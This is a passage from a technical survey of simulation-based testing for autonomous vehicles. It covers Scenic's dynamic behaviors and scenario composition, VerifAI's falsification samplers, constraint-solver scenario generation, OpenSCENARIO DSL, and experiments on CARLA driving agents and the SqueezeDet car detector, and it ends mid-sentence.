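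GPT-5, a language model, writes these constraints from an English description. Z3, a solver for logical formulas with arithmetic, then looks for values that satisfy them. Separate driving software controls the ego, which may not move as the plan assumes, so the system repeatedly passes the ego's actual state to Z3 and solves again for the rest of the run.

Rong and colleagues wrote 80 descriptions of encounters between the ego and one other car at an intersection, and used 20 for development. Their system produced the described encounter more often than ProSim, a neural network that simulates traffic, even though they gave ProSim the solver's planned positions as targets. ProSim most often failed on timing, for example by accelerating too slowly to meet the ego at the crossing point.

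In a separate experiment on four scenarios with hand-written constraints, solving repeatedly gave a 23% higher success rate than solving once at the start. The benefit came from two of the scenarios. In one of the others, repeated solving did slightly worse because the solver sometimes found no solution partway through.

GPT-5 takes minutes to write the constraints, but it writes them only once per description. Each call to the solver usually takes a fraction of a second, though difficult ones take several seconds. Rong and colleagues stop any call after 10 seconds. They did not run Scenic for comparison, so these times don't show how much faster a solver is than Scenic on the same scenes.

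A solver's advantage over rejection sampling is clearest for precise conditions, such as "the ego is exactly 30 meters from the crossing point and the other car exactly 20." A solver can treat this condition as two equations. If both distances vary continuously, the condition has probability zero, so rejection sampling would never end. If both are uniform over 50 meters and the engineer accepts an error of half a meter either way in each, one draw in 2500 succeeds on average.

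But a solver returns any solution that meets the constraints, rather than sampling from a stated distribution. If the gap must be between 1 and 3 meters, it may return 1 meter every time. Excluding earlier answers produces new ones, but does not ensure that they appear in the right proportions. Rong and colleagues did not measure whether their traffic was statistically realistic, and say that producing the most likely scenarios was not their aim. Their approach suits an engineer who needs one particular encounter, but it would not support a claim such as "the detector fails in 3% of traffic jams", which depends on how often each kind of jam occurs.

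A solver could in principle sample its solutions in the right proportions. Methods for doing this exist for formulas whose variables are only true or false, but in 2019 Fremont knew of none for the nonlinear constraints on real numbers that Scenic programs produce.

### Physics that the program does not contain

For a still scene, every requirement is an expression in the program, so a sampler can analyze how it depends on the random values. The sampler can't do this when agents move. Fremont and colleagues point out that Scenic does not model how an agent's actions affect the world, so the program in effect contains an unknown function. Scenic can record that a car braked at half force, but only the simulator computes where the car stopped. Inference methods that need to differentiate or invert a formula for the outcome therefore don't work here.

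Reachability pruning avoids this by using a crude bound on speed. Rong and colleagues replace the physics with their own equations for constant acceleration, but these ignore any sideways movement within the lane.

Otherwise the only way to learn whether a run meets a requirement is to simulate it. If an event occurs in 1% of runs and each run takes 20 seconds, rejection sampling needs about 33 minutes of simulation for every run it keeps. A Markov chain that only needs to run the program would still work, but each proposed change would require another simulation.

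## Scenarios that unfold over time: a car running a red light

To describe moving traffic, a Scenic program needs a starting scene and instructions for every road user it controls. The other cars have to respond to the ego, whose actions aren't known in advance, so fixed tracks would not work. Fremont and colleagues therefore added behaviors to the language. A behavior is a function that runs alongside the simulation and chooses one agent's next actions based on the current state of the world. An action is an instantaneous operation, such as setting the steering angle or turning on the headlights.

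Here is a behavior for a driver who stands at a red light and sets off anyway when the ego comes near:

```
behavior RunRedLight(speed, trigger):
    while (distance from self to ego) > trigger:
        wait
    try:
        do FollowLaneBehavior(speed)
    interrupt when self.distanceToClosest(Car) < 8:
        take SetThrottleAction(0), SetBrakeAction(1)
```

### Functions that pause

Simulated time advances in small, equal steps, and a behavior pauses once per step. In line 3, `wait` means "do nothing in this step". Scenic suspends the function there, lets the simulator advance one step, and then resumes the function, which compares the distance with `trigger` again. A `take` statement gives the agent one or more actions and then pauses the function in the same way. A loop that contains neither statement would run forever without any simulated time passing.

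Once the ego is close enough, `do` in line 5 starts another behavior and waits for it to finish. That behavior, `FollowLaneBehavior`, comes from Scenic's driving library and never finishes by itself. At each step, it computes the throttle and steering that keep the car in its lane. It does not handle traffic lights, so this car drives through the intersection on red. Fremont and colleagues use a separate behavior for traffic lights.

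A program can give a car this behavior by writing `new Car with behavior RunRedLight(Range(5, 12), 20)`. Scenic draws the speed together with the rest of the starting scene. If a `Range` appears inside a behavior, Scenic draws a value during the simulation each time it runs that line. In one example by Fremont and colleagues, a driver brakes for any pedestrian closer than a threshold of 4 to 7 meters. Scenic draws the threshold once, when the behavior starts, but draws a new braking strength at every step in which the car brakes.

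### Interrupts and their order

The `try` block makes the car brake for nearby cars without changing the library's lane-following code. At the start of every step, Scenic checks the condition in line 6. If another car is less than 8 meters away, Scenic suspends lane following and runs line 7, which releases the throttle and brakes fully for one step. Once no other car is that close, lane following resumes where it left off.

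A `try` block can have several `interrupt` clauses. Later clauses take precedence, even while an earlier one is running. In an example by Fremont and colleagues, a car follows its lane, overtakes if an obstacle is less than 20 meters ahead, and takes evasive action if a collision is less than 5 seconds away. Because the collision clause comes last, the evasive action suspends the overtaking if an oncoming car appears while the car is overtaking. When the danger is over, the car finishes overtaking and then returns to lane following.

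If one `try` block contains another, the interrupts of the outer block take precedence. So an engineer can wrap an existing driver in a new block that makes the car stop for 5 seconds when it reaches a certain area, without knowing how the driver works. But the stop also takes precedence over collision avoidance, so the car will brake in that area even with a truck close behind it.

Resuming a suspended behavior can go wrong if the situation has changed. A car that swerves onto the shoulder to avoid an accident is no longer in a lane when lane following resumes. Programmers can therefore give a behavior preconditions, which Scenic checks when the behavior starts, and invariants, which it checks both then and whenever the behavior resumes. A behavior for merging, for example, can require that the car is on the same road as its new lane but not yet in that lane. If a check fails, Scenic discards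 the whole run, unless the programmer catches the error and provides a remedy, such as steering back onto the road. A programmer who does not want the behavior to resume can leave the `try` block with `abort`.

### Which runs count

Requirements can filter whole runs as well as scenes. `require always` discards a run if a condition is ever false, and `require eventually` discards it if the condition is never true.

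For more complicated rules, a programmer can write a monitor, a function that runs in parallel with the agents and checks the state of the world at each step. In one example, cars A and B must both enter an intersection before car C. The monitor records whether A and B have entered, and requires C to be outside until both have. Monitors can also end a run, for instance after the ego has spent 30 steps in an intersection.

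These requirements determine which runs belong to the scenario. They have to stay separate from the specification, which determines whether the ego passed the test. If an engineer wrote "always stay 5 meters away from the crossing car" as a `require` statement, Scenic would discard every run in which the ego failed, and the ego would appear to have a perfect record.

Requirements that involve the ego can cause a milder form of this problem. If a program requires the ego to enter the intersection at some point, it discards the runs in which an overcautious ego never enters. Two driving systems tested with the same program may then face different mixtures of traffic.

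### Combining scenarios

A drive through a city involves more than one event. In Scenic, a programmer can turn an event into a named scenario with its own parameters, preconditions and invariants. Its `setup` block creates the objects, and its `compose` block can start other scenarios:

| Code in the `compose` block | Effect |
|---|---|
| `do RedLightRunner(), ParkedCar()` | both run at the same time |
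| two `do` statements on separate lines | the second starts when the first ends |
| `do choose RedLightRunner, Jaywalker, ParkedCar` | Scenic picks one at random |
| `do shuffle RedLightRunner, Jaywalker, ParkedCar` | all three run, in random order |

The random forms only start scenarios whose preconditions hold. On a road without a shoulder, `ParkedCar` is not available, so `do choose` starts each of the other two half the time, if their preconditions hold. If none of the three can start, Scenic discards the run. In a sequence, a scenario with no end condition would block everything after it, so the programmer has to add a limit such as `for 30 seconds`.

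Interrupts also work between scenarios. Suppose the ego is following a lead car. When the ego comes within 10 meters, an interrupt can start a second scenario in which a parked car pulls out in front of the lead car. If the lead car's normal behavior can't handle this, the second scenario can override that behavior with one that avoids collisions. Scenic restores the original behavior when the second scenario ends. An override can't set a car's position or speed, which change only through actions and the simulator's physics.

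Scenarios that start partway through a run can also create objects. Fremont and colleagues warn that cars may then appear out of nowhere, and suggest requiring a new parked car to be out of the ego's sight when it is created.

### A starting scene and a policy

Formally, each sample from a dynamic Scenic program consists of a starting scene s₀ and a policy π. The policy is a function that maps the scenes so far to the actions of all agents at the current step t:

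aₜ = π(s₀, s₁, …, sₜ)

The policy depends on the whole history because behaviors have memory. For example, if a car should stop only once in a certain area, its behavior must record whether it has already stopped there. The policy may also make random choices, and it can return a signal to end or discard the run instead of returning actions.

The simulator supplies the physics, so the program does not define trajectories. Fremont and colleagues left physics out of the language because actions have different effects on cars, aircraft and underwater vehicles. The same program can therefore produce different runs in two simulators with different tire models, even if the starting scene and the policy are identical, so a failure rate describes a particular combination of program, simulator and ego.

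Scenic's *Execution of Dynamic Scenarios* sets out what happens in one time step, in this order:

1. Scenic checks the time limits, invariants and requirements of the running scenarios, and runs each `compose` block until it waits.
2. It saves any measurements that the program records.
3. It runs each monitor until the monitor waits.
4. If the simulation should now end, Scenic skips the remaining steps.
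5. It runs each agent's behavior until the behavior takes an action or waits, and saves the chosen actions.
6. It carries out the actions of all agents.
7. The simulator computes one step of motion, and the clock advances.
8. Scenic reads the new position, speed and other changing properties of every object from the simulator.

When the simulation ends, Scenic checks the requirements still open, such as `require eventually`, and discards the run if any is unmet.

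Scenic collects all the actions before carrying any out, so all agents respond to the same scene. Suppose the red-light runner is 8.2 meters from the nearest car. The condition on line 6 of its behavior is false, so the car keeps following its lane. The simulator moves both cars, and Scenic reads a new distance of 7.6 meters. In the next step, the car brakes fully but can't stop at once, so the gap keeps shrinking for a while. The smallest gap depends on the brakes and tires in the simulator.

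### The right turn in CARLA

Fremont and colleagues tested an example driving agent that comes with the CARLA simulator. The agent follows lanes, obeys traffic lights and avoids collisions. It has no perception components, so the test covered its decisions and control but not its ability to recognize a car.

In the test, the agent approaches an intersection to turn right, and its light changes from red to green. At the same time, a crossing car runs a red light, and the agent has to either yield or make the turn. The crossing car slows down if it gets too close to a car in front of it. Three things vary at random:

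- the distance between the two cars at which the agent's light turns green, from 10 to 30 meters
- the crossing car's speed, from 5 to 12 meters per second
- the location, which can be any four-way intersection on the map

In the preprint, Fremont and colleagues gave the first range as 10 to 20 meters, which does not fit their finding that most failures occurred between 15 and 25 meters. The journal version gives 10 to 30 meters, the range used here.

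The specification required the agent to stay more than 5 meters from the crossing car at all times. VerifAI used the same Scenic code to run 2,000 simulations on each of two CARLA maps, Town05 and Town03. The agent violated the specification in about 21% of runs on Town05 and 17% on Town03.

The distance at which the light changed had the largest effect. Half of all runs fell between 15 and 25 meters, so if most failures did too, the failure rate in that range on Town05 was between 21% and 42%. Distance likely matters because a crossing car that is very close when the light changes has probably passed before the agent starts moving, while one that is far away leaves the agent time to complete its turn first.

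Some intersections were much harder for the agent than others. Among the most extreme ones, Fremont and colleagues found that it failed most often where the roads had four lanes and the turning radius was about 6.5 meters. When they tested the agent again at such intersections, the two cars often merged into the same lane at the same moment. A test written for a single location could easily have missed this failure.

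The percentages are not crash rates, since a car can come within 5 meters of another without touching it. The crossing car also contributed to the failures by running the light and by following the agent closely after a merge. The percentages also depend on the chosen ranges, and real drivers who run red lights don't pick their speeds uniformly between 5 and 12 meters per second.

### The same event in three other languages

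Other languages can also describe this event, but they differ in which parts of the work they leave to the tool. *Paracosm* (Majumdar, Mathur and colleagues, 2019) presents a language and test generator built on the Unity game engine. The company Foretellix published the Measurable Scenario Description Language (M-SDL) in 2020. The standards association ASAM (2026) publishes the industry standard, OpenSCENARIO DSL (domain-specific language).

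| Language | How an engineer would describe the red-light runner | What the tool has to do | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenic | as a behavior that chooses actions step by step | draw values from the program's distributions | always part of the program |
| Paracosm | as an object that reacts to a stream of the ego's positions | choose values from ranges and lists | not in the language |
| M-SDL | as smaller scenarios combined under constraints | find values that satisfy the constraints | optional |
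| OpenSCENARIO DSL | as actions of cars and traffic lights under constraints | find a complete run that fits the description | mostly through external functions |

In Paracosm, every object receives and produces streams, which are sequences of values over time. Majumdar and colleagues give the example of a jaywalking pedestrian who receives the stream of the car's positions and starts to walk when the car comes within a set distance. A car running a red light could use the same trigger. The programmer specifies a range or a list for each value left open, and the tool chooses values that leave no large gaps between tests.

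They used this pedestrian to test a neural network that drives from camera images. The walking speed ranged from 2 to 10 meters per second, which is as fast as an elite sprinter, and the trigger distance from 30 to 60 meters. When the tool chose values at random, 7 out of 100 tests ended in a collision. There were 10 collisions when it spread the values evenly, and 20 when it used its last 15 tests to search near the worst cases it had found. The network was the same each time, so these shares reflect the search method and don't estimate how often the car would hit a pedestrian.

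A car can satisfy the 5-meter distance rule in the CARLA test by never moving. Majumdar and colleagues address this problem in a test of the same type of network following another car, where they counted a run as a failure if the tested car moved less than 5 meters. They report no collisions in 49 tests with dense fog, but the car hardly moved in 15 of them. A rule against collisions alone would have made dense fog look like the safest condition. Their fog figures are missing 2 of the 14 collisions that they count elsewhere.

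Paracosm has no equivalent of Scenic's interrupts or its declarative constraints, which state a condition for the tool to satisfy. According to Fremont and colleagues, M-SDL has such constraints and can combine scenarios much as Scenic does. They say Scenic's advantages over M-SDL are that it describes geometry more conveniently and can be used beyond driving.

OpenSCENARIO DSL leaves the most for the tool to decide. ASAM's *7.6 Semantics* (version 2.0.0) defines a scenario by the traces, or records of runs, that it accepts. The standard does not define how to choose the next step of a run, so each tool needs its own method for producing an acceptable trace. Scenic, by contrast, specifies how agents choose their actions at every step.

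For the red-light test, an engineer would need to control the traffic lights. ASAM's *8.15 Traffic lights*, from version 2.2.0, describes the action `set_group_semantic_state`, which can switch the ego's light to `go`. Its `sync` option also sets the other lights at the intersection to states compatible with it. Without this option, the crossing car's light might also be green, and the car would not be breaking any rule. The engineer would then constrain the crossing car to enter the intersection while its light is in the `stop` state.

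Like a constraint solver, a tool that follows the standard may choose the same crossing speed every time, so failure rates from two tools may not be comparable. Distributions could solve this, but the standard does not yet include all the planned functions for them. ASAM's *Annex C* (version 2.1.0) shows how to use external functions instead. Version 2.2.0 (ASAM, 2026) still covers parameter distributions in an annex marked "informative", so it is not binding. The standard has built-in support for coverage metrics, which track how much of the intended range the tests have reached. These help find gaps in a set of tests, but they don't measure how often a failure would occur.

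ASAM released the current version, 2.2.0, on March 19, 2026. The standard is meant for large-scale testing of automated vehicles and driver-assistance systems in simulation, on test tracks, and in setups that combine simulation with real hardware. Its 26 listed authors include BMW, Bosch, Volvo and Foretellix. ASAM says the standard is in maintenance mode, though it still collects change requests.

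A separate standard, OpenSCENARIO XML, describes scenarios with precisely fixed movements. OpenSCENARIO XML and OpenSCENARIO DSL were once versions 1.x and 2.x of a single standard, but according to ASAM's *5 Backward compatibility*, they are not compatible. Engineers sometimes use both, for example by generating a precise XML scenario from an abstract DSL one.

Rong and colleagues, who generate scenarios with a constraint solver, object that such languages are rigid and laborious to maintain, because someone has to extend them whenever something new appears in real traffic. The standard's chapter on traffic lights illustrates the work involved, since it defines separate signal icons for trams, buses, cyclists and people on horseback.

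## Searching for failures with VerifAI: traffic cones and a balancing pole

In one of the first examples that Dreossi and colleagues published for VerifAI, a disabled car stands behind three traffic cones on a simulated street in downtown Berkeley, and the ego has to change lanes to get past. An ordinary line detector keeps the ego in its lane, and a neural network estimates the distance to the cones from camera images. When the estimate falls below 15 meters, the ego changes lanes after a short delay. VerifAI's *Tutorial / Case Studies* describes the delay as the reaction time of a human driver warned by the network.

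VerifAI has four parts: a feature space, samplers that search it, a monitor and an error table. An engineer can build the feature space in Python from intervals and finite sets, or let a Scenic program define it. VerifAI's *Basic Usage* builds one for the traffic cones with ten continuous and three discrete features. The cruising speed runs from 10 to 20 (the example gives no unit), the reaction time runs from 0.7 to 1 second, and three numbers set the disabled car's color. The sampler picks one point in this space before each run and does nothing more during that run.

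The monitor can score a run with either a temporal logic formula or the engineer's own code. For the cones, the formula required the ego to keep a minimum distance from them and not to overshoot while changing lanes. Besides the error table, VerifAI can keep a table of the tests that passed. The settings in *Basic Usage* leave it off, but it is worth having, because finding mostly orange cars in the error table means little unless the engineer also knows how many tests with orange cars passed.

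Color seems to have mattered in one counterexample. The disabled car was orange, and the network failed to detect the cones in front of it, so the ego changed lanes too late and crashed into the car. Dreossi and colleagues present this as an automatic discovery, which is fair, although the choice of ranges may have helped. If the three color numbers in *Basic Usage* stand for red, green and blue, the middle of their range is a brownish orange. Positions, speed and reaction time also varied between tests, so a single crash doesn't prove that the color caused the miss. An engineer could check by repeating the run with a blue car and everything else unchanged.

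### Steering a Scenic program from outside

Active samplers could not originally steer a Scenic program, because its distribution was fixed. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, therefore added external parameters, which are values that an outside sampler supplies. In Scenic 3 syntax, after a line that loads a world model, a program might read:

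```
param verifaiSamplerType = 'ce'
ego = new Car
new Car ahead of ego by VerifaiRange(5, 15)
```

VerifAI's cross-entropy sampler (`'ce'`) now chooses the gap between the cars, while Scenic still draws their models and colors from the usual distributions. Without the first line, VerifAI would use its Halton sampler. According to Scenic's documentation, an engineer who suspects where the failures are can also start the cross-entropy search from a distribution concentrated there.

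Each time Scenic tries to generate a scene, it gets the external values before drawing any others. An active sampler needs a score for its last choice, but a rejected scene never reaches the simulator, so Scenic passes the sampler a substitute value. According to a comment in Scenic's source code, the default is positive so that the cross-entropy sampler won't update, and users of other active samplers should set a suitable value by hand.

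The default score for a rejected scene is 1, which could badly mislead Bayesian optimization. Suppose the score is a distance in meters and ordinary passing runs score between 5 and 10. A rejected scene then looks like a near miss, and the search moves toward scenes that break the requirements, such as ones with overlapping cars. A large substitute score avoids this but may steer the search away from nearby valid scenes.

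### Uniform and Halton sampling

Uniform random sampling draws every value independently of earlier tests. If failures fill a share q of the feature space, the probability of finding at least one in n runs is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

For q = 1%, this probability is 63% after 100 runs and 95% after 300. The formula does not depend on the number of features, so random search works in a large feature space as long as failures are not too rare.

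Random points also form clumps and leave gaps. A Halton sequence fills the space more evenly. To get the value of a feature for test number n, the sampler writes n in a prime base, reverses the digits and puts them behind the point. The first feature uses base 2, the second base 3, the third base 5, and so on. For the cruising speed and reaction time in the cones example, the first five tests are:

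| Test | Base 2 | Reversed | Speed | Base 3 | Reversed | Reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 = 1/2 | 15 | 1 | 0.1 = 1/3 | 0.80 s |
| 2 | 10 | 0.01 = 1/4 | 12.5 | 2 | 0.2 = 2/3 | 0.90 s |
| 3 | 11 | 0.11 = 3/4 | 17.5 | 10 | 0.01 = 1/9 | 0.73 s |
| 4 | 100 | 0.001 = 1/8 | 11.25 | 11 | 0.11 = 4/9 | 0.83 s |
| 5 | 101 | 0.101 = 5/8 | 16.25 | 12 | 0.21 = 7/9 | 0.93 s |

Each new speed lands in one of the widest remaining gaps. When there are many features, the samples take longer to spread evenly. In a plain Halton sequence, the ninth and tenth features use bases 23 and 29, so their values start 1/23, 2/23, 3/23 and 1/29, 2/29, 3/29. Both rise together for the first 22 tests, so none of those tests combines a high value of one with a low value of the other.

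### Samplers that use earlier scores

Simulated annealing moves through the feature space in small steps. It changes the current point slightly and runs the test. If the score falls, which means the run came closer to a violation, it moves to the new point. If the score rises by Δ, it moves there anyway with probability

exp(−Δ / T)

The temperature T starts high and falls during the search. A step that worsens the score by 0.5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at T = 1 but only a 0.7% chance at T = 0.1. Early on, the search can therefore leave a region where every small change makes the score worse. Dreossi and colleagues list this method among the passive samplers, while VerifAI's *Search Techniques* lists it as active. "Active" is the better label because the method needs the score to decide whether to accept a step.

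The cross-entropy sampler divides the range of each feature into buckets and gives each bucket a probability. Scenic's interface uses five buckets unless the programmer specifies otherwise, so each starts at 0.2. After a failure, the sampler shifts probability toward the buckets that produced it. A common way to do this is to blend the old estimate with the new evidence, as ESIEE's *Stochastic optimization*, a page of French course notes, does for a normal distribution. Applied to buckets, the rule is

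new probability = (1 − α) × old probability + α × share of failures in the bucket

With α = 0.1, a single failure in the fifth bucket raises that bucket's probability to 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28 and lowers the other four to 0.18 each. Ten failures in a row would raise the fifth bucket's probability to 0.72.

If the sampler updates only after failures, as the comment in Scenic's code implies, near misses have no effect on it. Until the first failure, it is no better than random sampling, and if 1% of the space leads to failure, finding the first one takes 100 runs on average. The sampler also treats each feature separately. Suppose the ego fails when it is fast and reacts late, and also when it is slow and reacts early. The sampler can learn that extreme speeds and extreme reaction times are dangerous, but not which pairs cause failures, so half of its draws would land in the two harmless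 combinations, fast with an early reaction and slow with a late one.

Bayesian optimization builds a statistical model of the score from all the runs so far, usually a Gaussian process. For every untested point, the model gives a predicted score and an uncertainty. One common rule is to test the point with the lowest value of prediction minus twice the uncertainty. A point with a predicted score of 2 ± 0.5 gets 1, and a point with 4 ± 3 gets −2. The sampler picks the second point, despite its higher predicted score, because its uncertainty is much larger. After the run, the sampler refits the model. Near misses also inform the model, which makes the method attractive when each simulation is slow.

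Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, added a multi-armed bandit sampler, which they also built to search under several ranked objectives. The name comes from a gambler who faces several slot machines and has to find the best one while playing. Here the machines are the buckets of a feature. After trying each bucket once, the sampler picks the one with the highest value of

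Qⱼ = μⱼ + √(2 ln t / Tⱼ)

where μⱼ is the share of tests in bucket j that failed, Tⱼ is the number of tests in that bucket, and t is the number of tests overall. The square root is large for buckets with few tests.

Suppose that after 100 tests, bucket A has had 40 tests with 12 failures and bucket B has had 5 tests with none. A's value is 0.30 + 0.48 = 0.78, and B's is 0 + 1.36 = 1.36, so the next test comes from B. If B still produces no failures, its value drops below A's after about 11 more tests.

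The published description contains two slips. Viswanadha and colleagues write at one point that the sampler minimizes Q, but their algorithm takes the maximum, as it must. Their list of steps also uses the number of failures instead of the share, which they use elsewhere in the paper and presumably meant here. With the number, A's value in the example would be about 12.5, and the sampler would hardly ever return to B.

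### A balancing pole and a crash in Tempe

VerifAI can also test a network that controls a machine directly. Dreossi and colleagues trained one to balance a pole on a moving cart, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning, in 100,000 practice episodes. They then varied the cart's starting position and rotation and the mass and length of the pole. During training, the cart had to stay within 2.4 meters of the center and the pole within 12 degrees of upright. The test allowed an extra 0.1 meters and about half a degree, according to VerifAI's tutorial. The controller still failed in 38 of 1,000 samples.

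The meaning of this number depends on how VerifAI drew the samples, which the paper describes inconsistently. The plot's caption describes random samples, while the text describes a search guided by the training reward. If the samples were uniformly random, the controller fails in about 3.8% of the tested space, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.8% to 5.2%. If the search was guided, the samples cluster where the controller is weak, so 3.8% does not estimate the failure rate across that space. Either way, VerifAI found 38 failures in a controller that had seemed robust.

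The same search can also be used to find successes. In another exercise, a car has to build up momentum to climb a steep hill. Dreossi and colleagues had VerifAI vary the training algorithm and the amount of training, and they reversed the sign of the score so that a "violation" was a setting that produced a working controller.

The third case reconstructs a real accident. In March 2017, a self-driving Uber car was going straight through an intersection in Tempe, Arizona, when a human driver turned left and hit it. Two lanes of stopped traffic had hidden the cars from each other until just before the impact. The Scenic program puts the two moving cars at random points on the center lines of their lanes. It places a stopped car between them, up to half a meter off center, and another stopped car 5 to 8 meters behind that one.

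This testing was random, with no search for the worst case. Dreossi and colleagues wanted to know whether a "smart intersection" could prevent the crash by warning the car going straight, which would then brake hard. An engineer can set the warning to go out before the turning car reaches the intersection, as it enters, or once it is some distance inside. They could repeat the random tests at each setting to determine how early the warning has to come. They describe this method but don't report how early that is.

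### Five simulators at once

Viswanadha and colleagues made VerifAI run several simulations in parallel, because a single run in a realistic simulator can take a minute or more. They tested this on seven scenarios based on the US road safety agency's list of typical pre-crash situations. Each search lasted 30 minutes in CARLA, with runs of at most about 30 seconds. A run failed if the centers of the ego vehicle and another vehicle came within 5 meters of each other.

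With five processes, VerifAI completed 2.73 to 5.04 times as many runs as with one, and 3.9 times as many on average. Five processes alone can't give more than a fivefold increase, so the highest figure must partly reflect shorter runs. Run length varies because some of the programs end a simulation early when a certain event occurs.

The extra runs narrowed the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate to between 44% and 61% of its former width. Viswanadha and colleagues compare this to doubling the coverage of the search space. That comparison is generous, because the interval shows how precisely the tests estimate the failure rate, and four times as many runs will halve its width whether or not they reach new kinds of situations. An active sampler also benefits slightly less from parallel runs than from sequential ones, because it has to choose the next test before the other four have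 finished.

Cross-entropy found the most counterexamples, the bandit sampler slightly fewer, and Halton the fewest. But cross-entropy's tests were concentrated in one part of the space, while the bandit sampler's were more spread out. Viswanadha and colleagues plot this spread but do not measure it. One counterexample is enough for an engineer who only needs to know whether a system can fail, but retraining a network or finding several separate bugs requires a variety of them.

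*SimFusion* (2026) saves time differently, by using a fast simulator alongside an accurate one. For each scenario, a trained predictor estimates whether the two would agree, and only scenarios with a high enough estimate go to the fast simulator.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Broad comparisons of search methods for driving tests are still scarce. *Drivora* (2026), a shared testing infrastructure that connects to 12 driving systems, lists one as future work. *D4+* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on VerifAI's samplers. It uses VerifAI, Scenic and CARLA to study a malicious driver. Four cars travel in a line on a highway, and the lead driver tries to make the cars behind crash into each other without being hit too. The followers use adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance to the car ahead. Each search had 100 runs per combination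 of settings.

| Maneuver of the lead car | Crashes found by Bayesian optimization | Crashes found by cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| one fixed pattern, 3 parameters | 246 | 185 |
| two bursts, 6 parameters | 178 | 169 |
| free choice every 6 seconds, starting from rest | 1,594 | 369 |
| free choice every 6 seconds, at steady speed | 1,840 | 869 |

Bayesian optimization did best every time, by a wide margin when the attacker could choose freely. The gap was smaller with six parameters than with three, so it does not simply grow with the number of parameters. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues suggest that 100 runs were too few for cross-entropy. If their sampler ignored near misses, as VerifAI's appears to do by default, it would have used some of those runs for random sampling.

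Many of the 1,594 crashes were similar, so there were fewer separate weaknesses than crashes. In the settings examined closely, the crashes found by Bayesian optimization fell into two or three clusters, mostly with full throttle followed by full braking.

*From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) counts types of collision instead. Its method searches first for conflicts between vehicles and then for collisions. On a straight road it found 11 types on average, while two earlier search tools, MOSAT and AV-Fuzzer, found 9 and 6. AV-Fuzzer converged quickly on a small set of types, much as cross-entropy did in the tests by Viswanadha and colleagues.

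The measured advantage of one search method over another also depends on the failure threshold. *Where World Models Break* (2026) tests learned predictive models, which are "world models" in a different sense from Scenic's. With 64 tests per search, random sampling reached the failure threshold of 1.60 in 10.9% of searches and a Bayesian method reached it in 40.6%, but their average best scores were 1.512 and 1.547, a difference of about 2%. Because the threshold was just above both averages, a small gain in score made a large difference to how many searches reached it.

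Researchers have also recently used language models to search for failures. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives GPT-5 mini the specification, the input names and the results of up to ten earlier runs, and asks it for the next test. Most of the paper's tasks, taken from the yearly falsification competition, involve choosing a signal over time, such as the throttle. The F-16 task, where only the starting state varies, is closer to choosing a scenario. On that task, GPT-5 mini found a crash on its first run in all ten attempts, as did FReaK, the best competition tool. Uniform random sampling found none in ten attempts of up to 1,500 runs each.

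Over all 21 specifications, the language model ranked first or tied for first on 14. Unlike a numerical optimizer, it can use the fact that an input is called "throttle" and the rule limits speed. The tasks have also been public for years, so the model may have seen solutions in its training data. It did much worse on some of them. For one specification of a neural network controller, it found a counterexample in only one of ten attempts, each limited to 100 runs, while random sampling succeeded in all ten, after 39 runs on average. Random sampling found a counterexample every time for 12 of the 21 specifications, so it makes sense to try it first.

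## Testing and debugging a car detector with images from a video game

In the study that introduced Scenic, Fremont and colleagues tested SqueezeDet, a 2017 neural network that detects cars in camera images fast enough to be used while driving. They used still images from Grand Theft Auto V, so the tests cover perception but not control.

The game cannot load a scene from a file, so the researchers wrote a plugin that calls the game's internal functions to place the cars and the camera and to set the time and weather. They made the road map from an overhead picture of the game world by turning the roads white and everything else black, then treating the edges as curbs. Errors in this map put some cars on sidewalks and medians, and the researchers removed those images by hand.

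SqueezeDet draws a box around each car it detects. A box counts as correct if the area it shares with the car's true box is more than half of the area the two boxes cover together. Two numbers then describe the result:

- precision = correct boxes / all boxes drawn
- recall = cars detected / all cars in the image

If an image shows two cars and the network draws three boxes, two of them correct, its precision is 67% and its recall is 100%. The figures below are averages over a set of test images.

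### Sunny noon and rainy midnight

Fremont and colleagues wrote four general programs, for scenes with one, two, three and four cars, each facing within 10 degrees of the traffic direction. They generated 1,000 images from each program and trained SqueezeDet on all 4,000. To test it on rainy nights, they only had to add two lines to the same programs:

```
param weather = 'RAIN'
param time = 0 * 60
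```

| Test images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| any time and weather | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| noon, sunny | 85.7% | 94.3% |
| midnight, rain | 72.8% | 92.8% |

On rainy nights the network found about as many cars as usual but drew more wrong boxes. Most of the extra boxes must have been duplicates or drawn where there was no car. If they had been badly fitting boxes around real cars, recall would have fallen too, because a car without a well-fitting box counts as missed.

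Fremont and colleagues suspected that the training set had too few rainy nights, since their default settings make rain rarer than sunshine, but they did not retrain the network to check. They also changed the time and the weather together, so the result does not show which of the two lowered performance. Test sets for rain at noon and clear weather at midnight would have separated the two effects.

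*Beyond Clear Skies* (2026), which tests drone detectors, isolates the effect of weather by pairing every bad-weather image with one of the same scene in clear weather. Rain reduced detection performance moderately, and falling leaves had almost no effect. The detectors' errors were mostly missed drones and rarely false detections, the reverse of SqueezeDet's errors on rainy nights.

### More overlapping cars in the training set

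In the second experiment, Fremont and colleagues tried to improve a training set without making it larger. Cars that partly hide each other are hard to detect, so the team wrote a program that places one car in view and a second 4 to 10 meters behind it along the line of sight. The second car is offset 1.25 to 2.75 meters to one side, which keeps part of it visible.

For comparison, the researchers used "Driving in the Matrix", an existing set of screenshots taken while the game's own software drove around at random. They trained SqueezeDet on 5,000 of these screenshots, then replaced 250 of them (5%) with images of overlapping cars and trained it again. They averaged the results over eight training runs with different random selections of images.

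| Test images and measure | Trained on screenshots only | Trained with 5% replaced |
|---|---|---|
| original test, precision | 72.9 ± 3.7 | 73.1 ± 2.3 |
| original test, recall | 37.1 ± 2.1 | 37.0 ± 1.6 |
| overlapping cars, precision | 62.8 ± 6.1 | 68.9 ± 3.2 |
| overlapping cars, recall | 65.7 ± 4.0 | 67.3 ± 2.4 |

The scores on the original test stayed the same, and precision on overlapping cars rose by 6.1 points. The spread between runs is about as large as that gain. If the ± figures are standard deviations, as is usual, the standard error of the difference is

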